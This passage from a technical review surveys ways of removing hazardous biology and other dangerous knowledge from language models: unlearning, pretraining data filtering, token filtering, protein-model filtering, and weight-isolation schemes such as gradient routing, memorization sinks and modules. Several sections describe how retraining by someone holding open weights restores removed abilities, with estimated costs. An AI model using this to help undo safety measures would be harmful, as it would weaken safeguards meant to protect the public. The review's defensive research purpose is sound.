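Some versions of gradient difference and RMU allowed almost no recovery, while others allowed most of the answers to return. The deep version of gradient difference also scored higher than the shallow one on a combined test of other abilities (0.56 versus 0.44), so deeper removal did not require more damage to those abilities. The models had learned about these authors in fine-tuning, as they had with Deeb and Roger's invented birth years. The table therefore shows that ordinary methods can remove some facts thoroughly, but not that they can do the same for facts learned in pretraining.

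### When the test teaches the answer

*Existing Large Language Model Unlearning Evaluations Are Inconclusive* (2025) objects that some recovery tests put the knowledge back into the model and then count it as recovered. Deeb and Roger similarly criticize tests that count the training steps a model needs to relearn its forget set. Without a baseline, the count does not show whether the model still had the knowledge or learned it again.

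Researchers can answer this objection by running the same test on a retrained reference model. Suppose an unlearned model answers 40 of 100 held-out questions correctly after retraining, and a reference model answers 10 correctly after the same retraining. Guessing or new learning may explain 10 of the unlearned model's correct answers, but not the other 30. Song and colleagues subtracted the reference model's result when they tested whether audit scores predicted recovery.

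WMDP has no such reference, but researchers can instead use facts that give no clues about one another, as Deeb and Roger did. When they applied their test to the published Zephyr model that had unlearned WMDP with RMU, most of the lost accuracy returned. The retraining probably did not teach the model the answers anew, because they had removed overlapping questions to keep the retraining set from giving away the test answers.

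*LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE* (2026) also found that RMU on Zephyr was easy to reverse. Accuracy on hazardous questions was near guessing after unlearning and rose by 27.8 percentage points after retraining. Across several models, the methods that had looked best before retraining regained the most. Part of this pattern is expected, because a model can only regain accuracy it has lost. In one exception, retraining seems to have partly repaired a model that unlearning had broken, rather than specifically restoring the targeted knowledge. A rise in accuracy therefore does not always show that the targeted knowledge has returned, even if the retraining text contains none of the answers.

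Independent facts work well for testing isolated details but not skill. Deeb and Roger give programming as an example. Any set of programming exercises will teach something that helps with the others, so a better score on the held-out exercises could come from new learning. Much of virology is like this too. For broad subjects, the only fair comparison is with a model trained without the material.

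### Methods built to resist relearning

Some methods try to make unlearning harder to reverse. RepNoise, an early example from 2024, adds noise to a model's internal representations of harmful material. Deeb and Roger retrained a RepNoise model supplied by the method's designers and, after searching widely for effective training settings, reached the same accuracy as when they retrained the original model. A defense can therefore appear to work because the attacker stopped searching too soon. Deeb and Roger also note that the designers of TAR, another 2024 method, had found that an attacker could defeat it by training only a small set of parameters.

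Yoon and colleagues think unlearned facts return because unlearning mainly suppresses repeated phrases. More varied wording in the forget set should force it to suppress the facts themselves, so they had GPT-4o rewrite each question in several ways before unlearning. After 50 steps of gradient ascent on the rewritten questions, none of the forgotten names returned during retraining on similarly worded questions about other authors. With the original wording, names had returned even after many steps of unlearning.

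Wu and colleagues found that facts are harder to unlearn when a model has learned them from several paraphrases. This does not contradict the remedy, because Yoon and colleagues used paraphrases only to broaden the unlearning, and their model had learned each fact from one wording. A fact learned from many documents may take many more rewordings to unlearn, or may survive all of them.

Varied wording also reduced collateral damage, because the model needed fewer steps to forget. A combined score on questions about the invented authors the model was meant to remember rose from 0.16 to 0.31. The model was still badly damaged, as the average probability it gave to correct answers about those authors rose only from 0.4% to 6%. Yoon and colleagues also found that training a model to refuse questions was much easier to undo than unlearning.

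*Orthogonal Boundary Unlearning for Dual-Use Concepts in Large Language Models* (October 2026) describes a more recent method. It reduced the rate at which Qwen3.5-4B complied with open-ended hazardous requests by 91.4%, but lowered the model's multiple-choice accuracy on computer security only from 49.3% to 48.0%. The model had mostly learned to refuse, and someone who had narrowed a problem to a few options could still use it to choose between them. Another model, Granite-4.2-3B, became substantially less accurate on hazardous questions, but also on MMLU.

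The paper also tested whether retraining on other hazardous text would reverse the change in Qwen. Multiple-choice accuracy had fallen so little that there was almost nothing to recover, and the test lasted only 100 training steps. It therefore provides little evidence of how well the method would resist a determined attacker.

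## Leaving dangerous material out of pretraining

A model cannot memorize a document that it never trained on. A developer who filters dangerous documents out of the training data avoids the main uncertainty of unlearning, which is whether the facts are still in the weights. Filtering is also the most direct test of whether removing dangerous facts must harm the rest of a model. Researchers can train one model on all the text and another on the filtered text, then compare how well they answer harmless questions. The harm from removing the facts is harder to measure in unlearning experiments, because the edit itself also damages the model.

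### How a filter works

*Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) describes in unusual detail a filter meant to keep models with 6.9 billion parameters from learning the biology that WMDP tests. The researchers worked mainly at EleutherAI, a non-profit AI research group, and the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI systems. They trained the models first on about 410 million web documents, or 500 billion tokens, and then on 50 billion tokens with a larger share of scientific papers, Wikipedia articles and practice questions.

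The filter first checked each document against a list of technical terms. To build the list, O'Brien and colleagues had a language model extract terms from 15,231 papers on hazardous biology, then kept 6,178 that were much more typical of those papers than of biology in general. Documents with fewer than two of these terms went into the training data without further checks. This step took little compute and cleared about 92% of the web documents.

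A classifier, which was a small language model trained on about 198,000 labeled documents, then scored the remaining 8% from 0 to 1 for hazardous content. O'Brien and colleagues discarded every document that scored above 0.0105, so the filter could discard a document even if the classifier gave it only a 2% chance of being hazardous. Building and running the whole filter added less than 1% to the computation needed to train a model.

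A filter can miss hazardous documents or discard harmless ones. On test documents with known labels, the word list caught 98% of the hazardous ones, but 42–56% of the documents it flagged were harmless. That share was probably higher on the real training data, where hazardous biology is much rarer than in the test set. O'Brien and colleagues did not measure it there because labeling enough documents would have been too much work. Random samples of what the full filter discarded included a Wikipedia article about a college basketball tournament cut short by the pandemic, a news report on oil prices, and a programmer's question about protecting code from reverse engineering.

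Missed documents are a bigger problem for common facts than for rare ones. Suppose the filter catches each hazardous document with a probability of 98%. A dangerous detail that appears in one document has a 2% chance of getting through. If it appears in 50 documents, the chance that at least one copy gets through is

$$1-0.98^{50}\approx 0.64.$$

A model might not learn the detail from a single copy. The calculation also assumes the misses are independent, but a classifier trained on English text may miss most documents in other languages. Even so, filtering should work best on details that appear in few documents.

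False alarms, by contrast, do the most damage to rare harmless facts. If the filter discards the only page that gives the seedings of a minor tournament, the model never learns them, which is the kind of loss Feldman's theorem describes. Using the word list alone, O'Brien and colleagues discarded 8.4% of the web documents, or about 35 million, and many of these must have contained harmless facts that appeared nowhere else in the data. Their benchmarks would barely detect this loss, because they test common knowledge and reasoning.

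### What the filtered models lost

Many WMDP questions are easy to guess. Always choosing the longest answer gives a score of 46%, compared with the 25% expected from random guessing. O'Brien and colleagues therefore used two harder versions of the biology test. The first excludes every question that three other models all answered correctly when shown only the options. In the second, the researchers calculate the probability the model assigns to each answer as a continuation of the question, without showing it the four options together. They count the most probable answer as the model's choice.

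| Test | No filter | Word list only | Word list and classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hazardous biology, multiple choice | 43.0% | 35.4% | 35.3% |
| Hazardous biology, options scored separately | 36.3% | 24.4% | 25.7% |
| MMLU (57 academic subjects) | 44.9% | 43.2% | 43.9% |
| HellaSwag (choosing a plausible continuation) | 55.8% | 55.9% | 55.4% |
| LAMBADA (predicting a passage's last word) | 47.1% | 47.3% | 51.8% |
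| PIQA (everyday physical reasoning) | 76.4% | 75.7% | 78.4% |

The filtered models did no better than guessing when they could not compare the options. On the multiple-choice version, they had more than half of the unfiltered model's margin over guessing. General knowledge of biology may have helped them rule out some wrong answers, or the wording may still have given clues.

Filtering did little harm to performance on general tests. MMLU fell by one or two points, and the other scores moved in both directions. Some of these changes are probably noise, since a short round of extra training on multiple-choice questions shifted LAMBADA by 8 to 10 points. All the models were trained on the same number of tokens, so other text replaced what the filter removed.

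The study can't show how much harmless virology the models lost. O'Brien and colleagues left virology out of their two main tests of harmless knowledge because it overlaps with WMDP. The unfiltered model was also weak, scoring 53% on the full biology test compared with 72% for Meta's Llama 3.1 8B, so the filter had less knowledge to keep out than it would in a stronger model of similar size.

Anthropic ran a similar experiment covering chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, report that their filter lowered a model's WMDP score from 33.7% to 30.8%. Guessing would score 25%, so the model lost a third of its lead over chance. They found no significant drop in mathematics, code, prose or MMLU, including its chemistry and biology questions. Stricter settings lowered performance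 mainly in chemistry and biology.

Their results also show how hard it is to check a filter in advance. Chen and colleagues compared several classifiers on documents written by a language model. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, given written instructions about what to flag, did best. It was too expensive to run on all the training data, so they used a smaller classifier for the first pass and Claude to review what it flagged. Models trained with this two-step filter scored slightly higher on hazardous questions than models trained without a filter, while the smaller classifier alone lowered the score. Chen and colleagues suspect this happened because real web pages differ too much from the test documents.

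### Filtering tokens instead of documents

A long article on the history of a city may contain two sentences about treating cholera. A document filter has to keep those sentences or discard the whole article. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (Rathi and Radford, 2026) tested a filter that removes only the relevant words. The models, with 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters, were too small to show much knowledge of weapons, so Rathi and Radford tried to remove medical knowledge while keeping knowledge of biology, the most closely related subject.

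Labeling individual tokens is difficult because the same word can belong to different subjects. "Virus" is medical in an article about influenza but not in one about computer security. Rathi and Radford used a *sparse autoencoder*, a tool that breaks a model's internal activity into many features, some of which people can describe in words. They identified 600 features related to medicine in one of Google's Gemma models and labeled a token as medical if at least two of them were unusually active on it. They then extended each label to neighboring tokens that showed some medical activity, to cover whole phrases.

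This procedure was too slow for the full training data, so they used its labels to train a much smaller classifier. They then tried two ways of filtering the medical tokens it flagged. With *loss masking*, the model reads these tokens but isn't trained to predict them. *Removal* also replaces them with a placeholder, so the model never reads them.

Rathi and Radford trained models with 521 million parameters after filtering from 3% to 50% of the tokens. For the same loss of medical ability, token filtering reduced biology ability less than document filtering did.

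To measure how the effect changes with model size, they asked how much computation an unfiltered model would need to predict medical text equally well. If a filtered model trained with computation *C* reaches a medical loss of *L*, and an unfiltered model needs only $C_0(L)$ to reach the same loss, then

$$\text{slowdown}=\frac{C}{C_0(L)}.$$

For the 1.8-billion-parameter model, the slowdown was about 30-fold with document filtering and more than 7,000-fold with token removal. The model trained with token removal predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with less than 1/7,000 of the computation. These ratios make the effect look larger than the change in loss would, because loss falls slowly as computation increases. Both filters had a larger effect on larger models, because unfiltered models improve at medicine faster than filtered ones as they grow.

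On two medical licensing and entrance exams, the largest filtered models scored about as well as guessing. Token filtering slightly lowered their scores in biology, but not in other sciences or the humanities.

The best classifier disagreed with 11% of the sparse autoencoder's labels. When Rathi and Radford changed more labels at random, even a small increase in errors made filtering much less effective. They could compensate for a poor classifier by having it flag almost anything that might be medical. Larger models could still learn most of the harmless material from the remaining text, but the strictest filters made the models worse at everything.

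Rathi and Radford warn that the trend with size might reverse. A sufficiently capable model might learn a subject from the few examples a filter misses. This would also weaken the case for filtering common knowledge, since some copies of a widely repeated fact are likely to get through.

### Removing viruses from protein models

Protein databases offer a cleaner test because they record which organism each protein comes from. Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) used these records to leave viral proteins out of the pretraining data in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*. The UK AI Security Institute, which had helped produce *Deep Ignorance*, published the study in October 2026.

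A protein is a chain of amino acids, which biologists write as a string of letters. A protein language model learns by filling in hidden letters in these strings. It can then estimate how a mutation would affect a protein. This helps people design medicines, but it might also help someone make a virus more dangerous.

Maiwald and colleagues trained models with 8 million to 3 billion parameters, based on the widely used ESM-2 design. Their strictest filter removed all viral proteins and their close relatives from other organisms, about 4.8% of the entries. At 650 million parameters, this raised the loss on viral proteins by 0.161. The loss on other proteins changed by at most 0.008 at every size, which is too little to matter.

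The researchers also had the models rank mutations by their effects and compared these rankings with laboratory measurements. A correlation of 1 would mean perfect agreement. Going from the smallest model to the largest raised the correlation for viral proteins by 0.196 without filtering, but by only 0.071 when the training data contained no viral proteins. For non-viral proteins, the improvement was about 0.23 with or without filtering.

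Retroviruses, the family that includes HIV, accounted for about 78% of the largest filtered model's total loss in predicting hidden letters, counting only families with enough test sequences. In the mutation test, the correlation fell by 0.342 for retroviruses but only 0.018 for the influenza family. Retroviruses were also the family the unfiltered models predicted best. A filter can only prevent a model from acquiring an ability it would otherwise have had, so an average over all viruses is a poor guide to how much protection filtering gives against any one of them.

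In Maiwald and colleagues' models, leaving out a dangerous subject caused almost no measurable loss elsewhere. When they removed only some viral families, performance on the others changed little, much as forgetting one kind in Feldman's basic model adds no errors on the rest. The filtered models even became slightly better at one task with non-viral proteins, predicting which distant parts of a folded chain touch.

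### How much retraining restores the ability

Anyone who downloads an open-weight model can try to teach it what the filter left out. O'Brien and colleagues trained their filtered models on 24,453 papers about hazardous biology. Two passes through the papers took about 10,000 training steps and 305 million tokens. Earlier tests on models of at least a billion parameters had used no more than 3,000 steps.

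O'Brien and colleagues compared filtering with *circuit breaking*, a method applied after pretraining that, much like RMU, disrupts a model's internal activity on hazardous text. The filtered models withstood over ten times as much retraining. When the researchers trained both kinds of model on ordinary Wikipedia articles instead, circuit breaking quickly stopped working, but the filtered models' scores on hazardous biology did not rise. Unlike the unlearned models that Deeb and Roger tested, the filtered models had no hidden facts to recover.

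Scores can rise after retraining without the model gaining new knowledge. In another experiment, O'Brien and colleagues trained filtered models on biology papers they had deliberately filled with errors. This often raised the models' scores on hazardous questions, although false statements should not teach correct answers. The researchers suspect the papers made the models more familiar with biological language and better at using clues in the questions.

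Rathi and Radford trained their filtered models on medical papers until they predicted such text as well as an unfiltered model. At 1.8 billion parameters, token removal required 13 times as much text as RMU did, but document filtering required only 1.5 times as much. By this measure, document filtering was barely more durable than unlearning, whereas *Deep Ignorance* reported a large advantage for filtering.

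In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) tried to make filtering more durable by using the discarded documents as examples of what the model should not learn. They also used medicine as a substitute for dangerous knowledge. They removed the most medical documents, which contained 20% of the training tokens. Then, after every 50 ordinary training steps on the remaining text, they took one step of gradient ascent on the most medical of the discarded documents.

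The table gives their results for models with about 1 billion parameters. The middle columns show how much each method raised the loss on correct answers to exam questions, compared with an unfiltered model. The last column shows how many tokens of medical papers the model needed before it predicted such papers as well as the unfiltered model.

| Method | General subjects | Biology | Medicine | Retraining needed |
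|---|---|---|---|---|
| Document filtering | +0.03 | +0.44 | +1.27 | 0.10 million tokens |
| Document filtering, then RMU | +0.16 | +1.13 | +4.69 | 0.15 million tokens |
| Token filtering | +0.12 | +1.01 | +3.04 | 0.23 million tokens |
| Document filtering with suppression | +0.16 | +0.59 | +4.09 | 2.09 million tokens |

Suppression during pretraining took about 20 times as much retraining to undo as document filtering alone, up from three times at 113 million parameters. It did little damage to general subjects but noticeably more to biology. Most of the damage to biology (0.44 of the 0.59) came from the filter, because removing a fifth of the training text to eliminate medicine also removes a lot of biology. A filter for one dangerous technique could be much narrower.

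Gradient ascent worked better than the six other suppression methods that Glarou and Jaggi tried in a small model, although it often ruins a finished model. They suggest that the ordinary training between suppression steps keeps restoring the model's useful abilities. At 521 million parameters, waiting until 60% of training was done to start suppression raised the retraining needed from about 14 times to 16 times the amount needed with filtering alone, but it also increased the biology loss from 0.70 to 1.02.

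A large initial loss of medical ability did not always last. The optimizer, which adjusts the weights, keeps running averages of recent gradients. When ordinary training and suppression shared these averages, the model looked far worse at medicine, but almost all of the extra loss disappeared within the first few retraining steps. Sharing the averages also did much more damage to the model's ability in biology, so the main experiments kept them separate.

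Maiwald and colleagues retrained their protein models on the viral sequences they had left out. Even the 3-billion-parameter model regained its ability to predict hidden letters after 12 to 20 hours on one Nvidia H100, a chip widely used for AI. At $4 an hour, this costs $47 to $79. Retraining slightly worsened predictions for non-viral proteins. At 650 million parameters, for example, it raised the loss on them by 0.011 to 0.026.

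### Why filtering looks both durable and cheap to undo

O'Brien and colleagues call their models the most tamper-resistant yet, while Maiwald and colleagues conclude that filtering is "not durable" against someone with modest computing power and the right data. Yet the retraining costs in the two studies are similar. Maiwald and colleagues estimate that one of the longest retraining runs in *Deep Ignorance* would cost about $50 if the data were ready to use. The table compares the amounts of retraining and gives each as a share of the model's original training data.

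| Study | Largest model | Test of recovery | Retraining tokens | Share of original training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| O'Brien and colleagues | 6.9 billion parameters | Questions on hazardous biology | 305 million, where the test ended | 0.06% |
| Glarou and Jaggi, filtering only | 1 billion | Predicting medical papers | 0.10 million | 0.0005% |
| Glarou and Jaggi, with suppression | 1 billion | Predicting medical papers | 2.09 million | 0.01% |
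| Maiwald and colleagues | 3 billion | Predicting viral proteins | Under 1.4 billion | Under 0.5% |

The protein model may have needed more retraining than the language model in *Deep Ignorance*, both in tokens and as a share of its original training. The studies disagree mainly because they use different standards. O'Brien and colleagues compared filtering with unlearning, which can often be undone in a few hundred training steps. Maiwald and colleagues asked whether an attacker could afford to reverse filtering. O'Brien and colleagues agree that 10,000 steps is not much in absolute terms, since anyone able to run 100 steps could almost certainly run thousands.

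Differences in the tests explain why Glarou and Jaggi's filtered model recovered so much faster. It counted as recovered once it predicted medical papers as well as the unfiltered model, which took 100,000 tokens, about as much text as a novel. That is far too little to contain the medical knowledge in a fifth of the training data. The model probably learned the vocabulary and style of medical papers, which would make their text easier to predict without teaching it many individual facts. Answering questions about hazardous biology requires more specific knowledge, so a model could quickly recover its ability to predict text and still lack most of the facts.

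The effect of model size is less clear. In Maiwald and colleagues' experiments, retraining took more compute as models grew, from under 0.5 exaFLOPs (units of 10<sup>18</sup> arithmetic operations) at 150 million parameters to 14–24 at 3 billion. Larger models learned faster from each batch, but filtering had also left them further behind their unfiltered versions. In Glarou and Jaggi's experiments, the amount of text needed to undo filtering alone stayed nearly constant across model sizes, at 100,000 to 130,000 tokens. Rathi and Radford found that the amount needed fell with size as a share of the original training. They had trained larger models on more text, while Maiwald and colleagues used the same amount for every size, which may explain the difference. None of these studies tested a model larger than 7 billion parameters, so they provide little evidence about the largest open-weight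 models.

For a language model, finding the right text could cost much more than the computing. Viral protein sequences, by contrast, are mostly public, and Maiwald and colleagues did not count the cost of collecting them. O'Brien and colleagues retrained on a collection that experts had already assembled for WMDP, a project that cost more than $200,000 in total. They estimate that an attacker might have to spend tens of thousands of dollars to collect similar papers, and that truly dangerous material could be harder to find. Their test also favored the attacker because the collection included papers used to write the WMDP questions, so an attacker with less relevant papers would probably recover less.

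The data an attacker needs also depends on whether the model lacks separate facts or a general pattern. Related proteins share patterns because they evolved from common ancestors, so a model can learn these patterns from some members of a viral family and apply them to others it has never seen. Maiwald and colleagues trained the filtered 3-billion-parameter model on laboratory measurements of mutations in non-viral proteins, and its average correlation on viral proteins rose from 0.141 to 0.214. That closed 63% of the original gap with the unfiltered model, although the unfiltered model still scored 0.091 higher after the same training. *Best Practices for Biorisk Evaluations on Open-Weight Bio-Foundation Models* similarly reports that models trained on filtered biological data may already represent some dual-use information internally, where a simple classifier can read it.

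An isolated fact usually offers no such shortcut. If a filter removed the only report that gives an exact temperature, an attacker would need that report to put the temperature back into the model, and so would already know it.

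## Storing facts in separable parts of a model

Filtering keeps a dangerous fact from every user of the model, including a vaccine researcher with a legitimate reason to ask, and it doesn't work on documents the filter misses. A developer can instead let the model memorize the fact but control where it is stored, so that they can remove it later. If this worked perfectly, the model could memorize every rare fact and the developer could still remove any of them. Some methods confine what the model learns from chosen text to designated weights, while others move rare facts into a separate memory or database.

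### Marking weights before training

In *Gradient Routing*, Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues (2024) added extra units to some of a network's layers, steered what the model learned from chosen text into those units, and deleted them after training. In a small model trained on children's stories, they tried to remove what it learned from stories that mention trees or forests. When they had labeled only some of these stories, gradient routing removed more than filtering did. But it also made the model worse at the other stories, and the damage grew with the amount of text they routed.

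They then tried virology in a model with 0.7 billion parameters, routing 20 common terms such as "virus" and "genome" to 80 units in each of eight layers. Deleting the units raised the loss on hazardous-biology papers by 1.69 and the loss on ordinary web text by 1.94, so it initially harmed general ability more than virology. Brief fine-tuning on web text repaired most of the general damage. After further retraining on two of the biology papers, the loss was 0.18 above its original level on biology papers and 0.03 above on web text. The deleted units had held some of the model's virology knowledge, but the rest of the network had also depended on them.

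*Beyond Data Filtering* (Shilov, Cloud and colleagues, 2025) introduces a stricter version called *selective gradient masking*. Before training, the developer marks a small part of the weights in every layer. The marked weights are called $\theta_F$ and the rest $\theta_R$. A classifier then sorts the training text into three groups, and training treats each group differently.

- **Flagged as hazardous.** The whole network predicts the next token, and training calculates a gradient for every weight. It then replaces $(\nabla_{\theta_F},\nabla_{\theta_R})$ with $(\nabla_{\theta_F},0)$, so the document changes only the marked weights.
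- **Confidently harmless.** Training switches the marked weights off while the model reads the document. The rest of the network learns to work without them.
- **Everything else.** Training proceeds normally, and the document can change any weight.

When training ends, the developer sets $\theta_F$ to zero.

### When nobody flags the document

Suppose a report gives the temperature for a step in making a toxic compound, and the classifier flags it. Training on the report then changes only the marked weights, so deleting them removes whatever the model learned from it. If the classifier misses a forum post on the same subject, training on the post can change the ordinary weights. The same would happen if a filter missed the post.

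With masking, however, the marked weights have already learned from flagged documents on the subject. They are active while the model reads the post and help predict it, which leaves less error for the ordinary weights to correct. Cloud and colleagues call this effect *absorption*. Shilov and colleagues tested for this by measuring gradients with masking turned off, and found that hazardous text produced much larger relative changes in the marked weights than in the ordinary weights.

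They also measured how much knowledge escaped into the ordinary weights:

$$\text{leakage}=\frac{\text{hazardous tokens an ordinary model would need to do equally well}}{\text{hazardous tokens the classifier missed}}.$$

The test used a 64-million-parameter model trained on children's stories in English and Spanish, with Spanish as the knowledge to remove. When the classifier missed 20% of the Spanish text, or 144 million tokens, the model retained as much Spanish as an ordinary model would learn from 965,000 tokens. Leakage, the second token count divided by the first, was about 0.007. It fell as models grew from 8 million to 64 million parameters. Filtering always has a leakage of 1, because a filtered model learns normally from whatever the filter misses.

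Spanish is an unusually easy case because its words and grammar differ from English in almost every sentence. Absorption may work less well for rare facts a model has to memorize. Training on flagged documents about toxic compounds can store the usual patterns of such documents in the marked weights, but not a temperature that appears only in the forum post. The model will still predict that number poorly, so the ordinary weights may store part of it. This could happen even if average leakage is low.

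### What masking costs compared with filtering

Shilov and colleagues ran a more realistic test on English Wikipedia with a 254-million-parameter model. They tried to remove biology, which made up 3.7% of the text, and compared masking with two filters. The weak filter discarded only biology articles. The strict one also discarded articles on medicine, chemistry and the environment.

The first three columns show how much less computation an unfiltered model would need to predict each kind of text equally well. A negative number means the method improved the model. The last column gives the amount of biology text needed to restore the unfiltered model's performance on biology.

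| Method | Biology | Related sciences | Other subjects | Retraining needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak filter | 95% | 7% | −10% | 85 million tokens |
| Strict filter | 96% | 67% | −15% | 92 million tokens |
| Selective gradient masking | 99% | 38% | 5% | 92 million tokens |
| RMU, after training | not given | not given | not given | 13 million tokens |

Masking removed the most biology knowledge and was as hard to reverse as strict filtering. It damaged knowledge of related sciences much more than the weak filter did, although some of that loss may reflect biology that the model would otherwise have learned from medical articles. The filters improved performance on other subjects because general text made up a larger share of the training data for the same amount of computation.

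As in the filtering studies, the retraining figures may partly reflect style and vocabulary. Some of the removal also seems to have been shallow. Shilov and colleagues compared the masked model with a weak-filter model that had less training but was equally good at general text. During retraining, the masked model regained biology knowledge faster at first, then at the same rate as the weak-filter model.

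A developer who wants the model to memorize facts before removing them faces a more basic problem. Even before deletion, the masked model was only about as good at biology as an ordinary model trained with 85% less computation, because the marked weights were a tiny part of the network and had to learn biology almost alone. A looser version, which let biology text change some shared weights, reduced this penalty to 30%. After deletion, its penalty on biology was 88%, lower than with either filter. The version that learned more biology also kept more of it after deletion.

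### Memorization sinks

In *Memorization Sinks*, Ghosal, Maini and Raghunathan (2025) wanted to separate what a model memorizes about particular documents from what it learns about language in general. They first tried masking gradients, much as Cloud and colleagues had. The general weights performed poorly because they learned nothing from the masked documents. These weights also came to depend on the memorization units, which were active during training, and performed worse when the researchers removed those units.

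Their alternative lets every document change the shared weights. It also sets aside a pool of units, called *sinks*, and gives each document an identification number that switches on a fixed subset of the sinks. Suppose a story appears in training 128 times. Between two appearances, thousands of other texts change the shared weights and tend to overwrite details found only in that story. Most of those texts leave many of the story's sinks switched off, so the details last longer there. Grammar and common words appear in nearly every text, so training keeps reinforcing them in the shared weights.

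After training, Ghosal and colleagues switched off all the sinks. In models with 360 million and 1.7 billion parameters, this closed at least half of the gap in loss between repeated stories and new ones. The models predicted new text about as well as ordinary models, and at least as well as models that had seen each story only once. But much of the memorized detail was still in the shared weights. The method still worked with errors in up to 10% of the identification numbers, but it isolated much less when 50% were wrong.

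Sinks don't require anyone to decide which documents are dangerous, but the developer does need to recognize copies of the same document. The experiments removed all memorization at once. In the smaller tests, each document activated 30% of the sinks. If these subsets are random, deleting one document's sinks would also delete about 30% of any other document's, which is too much overlap to remove a single document precisely. The study measured removal on repeated text, so it provides little evidence about singletons.

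The same study helps explain why removing facts after ordinary training is hard. Two methods of finding and deleting memorization units damaged the model less when they removed random strings than when they removed natural stories. Ghosal and colleagues also prove that, in a simplified network, ordinary training stores a memorized natural sequence using features that serve general language, even when separate features are available. An arbitrary code may therefore be easier to remove than a sentence about chemistry.

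*Natively Unlearnable Large Language Models* (2026) describes a later method that isolates knowledge by source. Its model averaged 56.0% on four general benchmarks, compared with 55.5% for an ordinary model of the same size. The two models did equally well on questions about details from particular Wikipedia articles. In these tests, storing knowledge by source did not reduce how much the model could know.

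### Modules for whole subjects

In *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026) gave a model one removable module for each sensitive subject. When the model trains on a virology paper, it uses the virology module and the shared weights together, but training always updates the module and only sometimes updates the shared weights. Training on general text occasionally switches on a random module, so that the rest of the model works equally well with or without it.

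Researchers trained an 800-million-parameter model on 16 billion tokens of general text and about 40 million tokens each on virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp. Removing a subject's module lowered performance on that subject about as much as filtering it out of the training data had, and general performance stayed close to that of an ordinary model. A single training run produced a model that could be used with any of 16 combinations of subjects, while filtering would need a separate run for each.

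The advantage over filtering appeared when labels were missing. Roland and colleagues removed the labels from half of the training data, then compared each model's loss on the removed subjects with that of an ordinary model at different points in its training. The filtered model matched the ordinary model at 85% of the way through training and the modular model matched it at 60%, so the modular model was less capable on those subjects. But they chose the missing labels at random, so the unlabeled papers resembled the labeled ones. A real classifier tends to miss particular kinds of document, such as those in other languages, and absorption might fail on those. Roland and colleagues list this kind of error as an open question in a blog post about the work.

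The results don't show what happens to individual facts. In the 800-million-parameter experiment, virology text changed the shared weights half of the time, and the model trained on each virology paper about three times. Each paper therefore had about a seven-in-eight chance of changing the shared weights at least once. Later training might overwrite a detail learned this way, but if a single detail such as a temperature survived, the average loss on virology would barely change.

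Roland and colleagues also trained models with 50 million to 5 billion parameters. Removal set larger models further back relative to ordinary models of the same size, and fine-tuning on virology restored less of the difference. However, larger models were still better than smaller ones at the removed subjects. The fine-tuning used only about half a million tokens, far fewer than the 305 million in *Deep Ignorance*, so it represents a weak attacker.

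*Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL* (2026) reports experiments that added modules to finished models of 8 billion and 32 billion parameters while keeping the models' own weights fixed. The experiments therefore don't show that the method can separate knowledge during pretraining at those sizes. Anthropic's *An off switch for dual-use knowledge in AI models* calls the work on modules preliminary and notes that no production Claude model uses it.

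*Toward Open Weight Models Without Risks* (2026) proposes leaving private knowledge in the released weights but locking it behind a secret key, which adds about 5% to the cost of pretraining. Unlike deletion, this protects the knowledge only as long as nobody finds the key or another way to reach it.

### Memories attached to a small model

Pouransari, Grangier and colleagues (2025), in *Pretraining with hierarchical memories*, keep most rare facts outside the main model instead of marking weights for removal. The work comes from Apple, which wants capable models that fit on a phone. A small *anchor model* is always in use, and a much larger bank of weights supplies a few blocks at a time.

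The researchers sorted 3.2 billion web documents into 16 clusters by topic, then split each cluster into 16 smaller ones, and so on for four levels. Each cluster can have its own block of weights. To answer a question about an obscure element, the system finds the matching cluster at each level and adds those blocks to the anchor model. If a block at level *l* has $s_l$ weights, then

$$\text{weights fetched}=\sum_{l=1}^{4}s_l,\qquad \text{weights in the bank}=\sum_{l=1}^{4}16^l s_l.$$

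A 1.4-billion-parameter anchor model could draw on a bank of 21.1 billion weights while fetching only 153 million of them per question. Every document changes the anchor, but a block changes only when the model trains on documents from its cluster. As with sinks, this protects rare details from training on unrelated text.

In the clearest test, the task was to give the atomic numbers of chemical elements. For the fifth of elements that appear least often in the training data, the 1.4-billion-parameter model was right 17% of the time without a memory and 83% with one.

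The next table shows average accuracy on two groups of benchmarks. As a control, Pouransari and colleagues gave each anchor model a generic block of the same size that did not depend on the question.

| Anchor model | Common knowledge, generic block | Common knowledge, fetched blocks | Specific knowledge, generic block | Specific knowledge, fetched blocks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 160 million parameters | 47.9% | 48.7% | 35.7% | 40.3% |
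| 410 million | 55.5% | 56.1% | 41.8% | 45.9% |
| 1.4 billion | 64.4% | 64.5% | 51.3% | 54.9% |

Fetching the right blocks raised scores on specific knowledge by about four points and hardly affected scores on common knowledge. This fits the curvature evidence that recall and reasoning rely on different directions in the weights. It also suggests that a developer could delete blocks without making the anchor model much worse at general tasks.

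Pouransari and colleagues approximated deletion by blocking the best-matching sixteenth of the bank, which cut the 410-million-parameter model's accuracy on atomic numbers from 70% to 20%. However, a sixteenth of the bank corresponds to about 200 million documents. Even the smallest blocks in the 1.4-billion-parameter system cover about 780,000 documents each on average, so deleting one to remove a single dangerous detail would also remove many harmless facts.

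The anchor model trains on every document, so it can memorize rare facts too. The problem is worse when a developer adds a memory to a finished model. Llama 3.2 1B gave 96.6% of the atomic numbers correctly both with and without a memory attached, so deleting the memory would not remove the facts Llama had already learned.

### Looking facts up in a database

In *Pre-training Large Memory Language Models with Internal and External Knowledge*, Zhao, Zalouk and colleagues (2025) put individual facts in a database and trained models to look them up. Each entry links a person and a relation, such as "date of birth", to a value. This would suit the obituary birthdays well, because a developer could make the model forget one birthday by deleting one entry.

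A language model built the database of 54.6 million entries by marking facts in about 3 billion tokens of Wikipedia text and inserting a lookup before each one. The model being pretrained on this text learned to write the lookups and to continue each sentence after receiving the answer. The loss excluded the answers, so training did not directly reward the model for memorizing them. Ordinary retrieval systems also give a model outside text, but they leave the facts in its weights.

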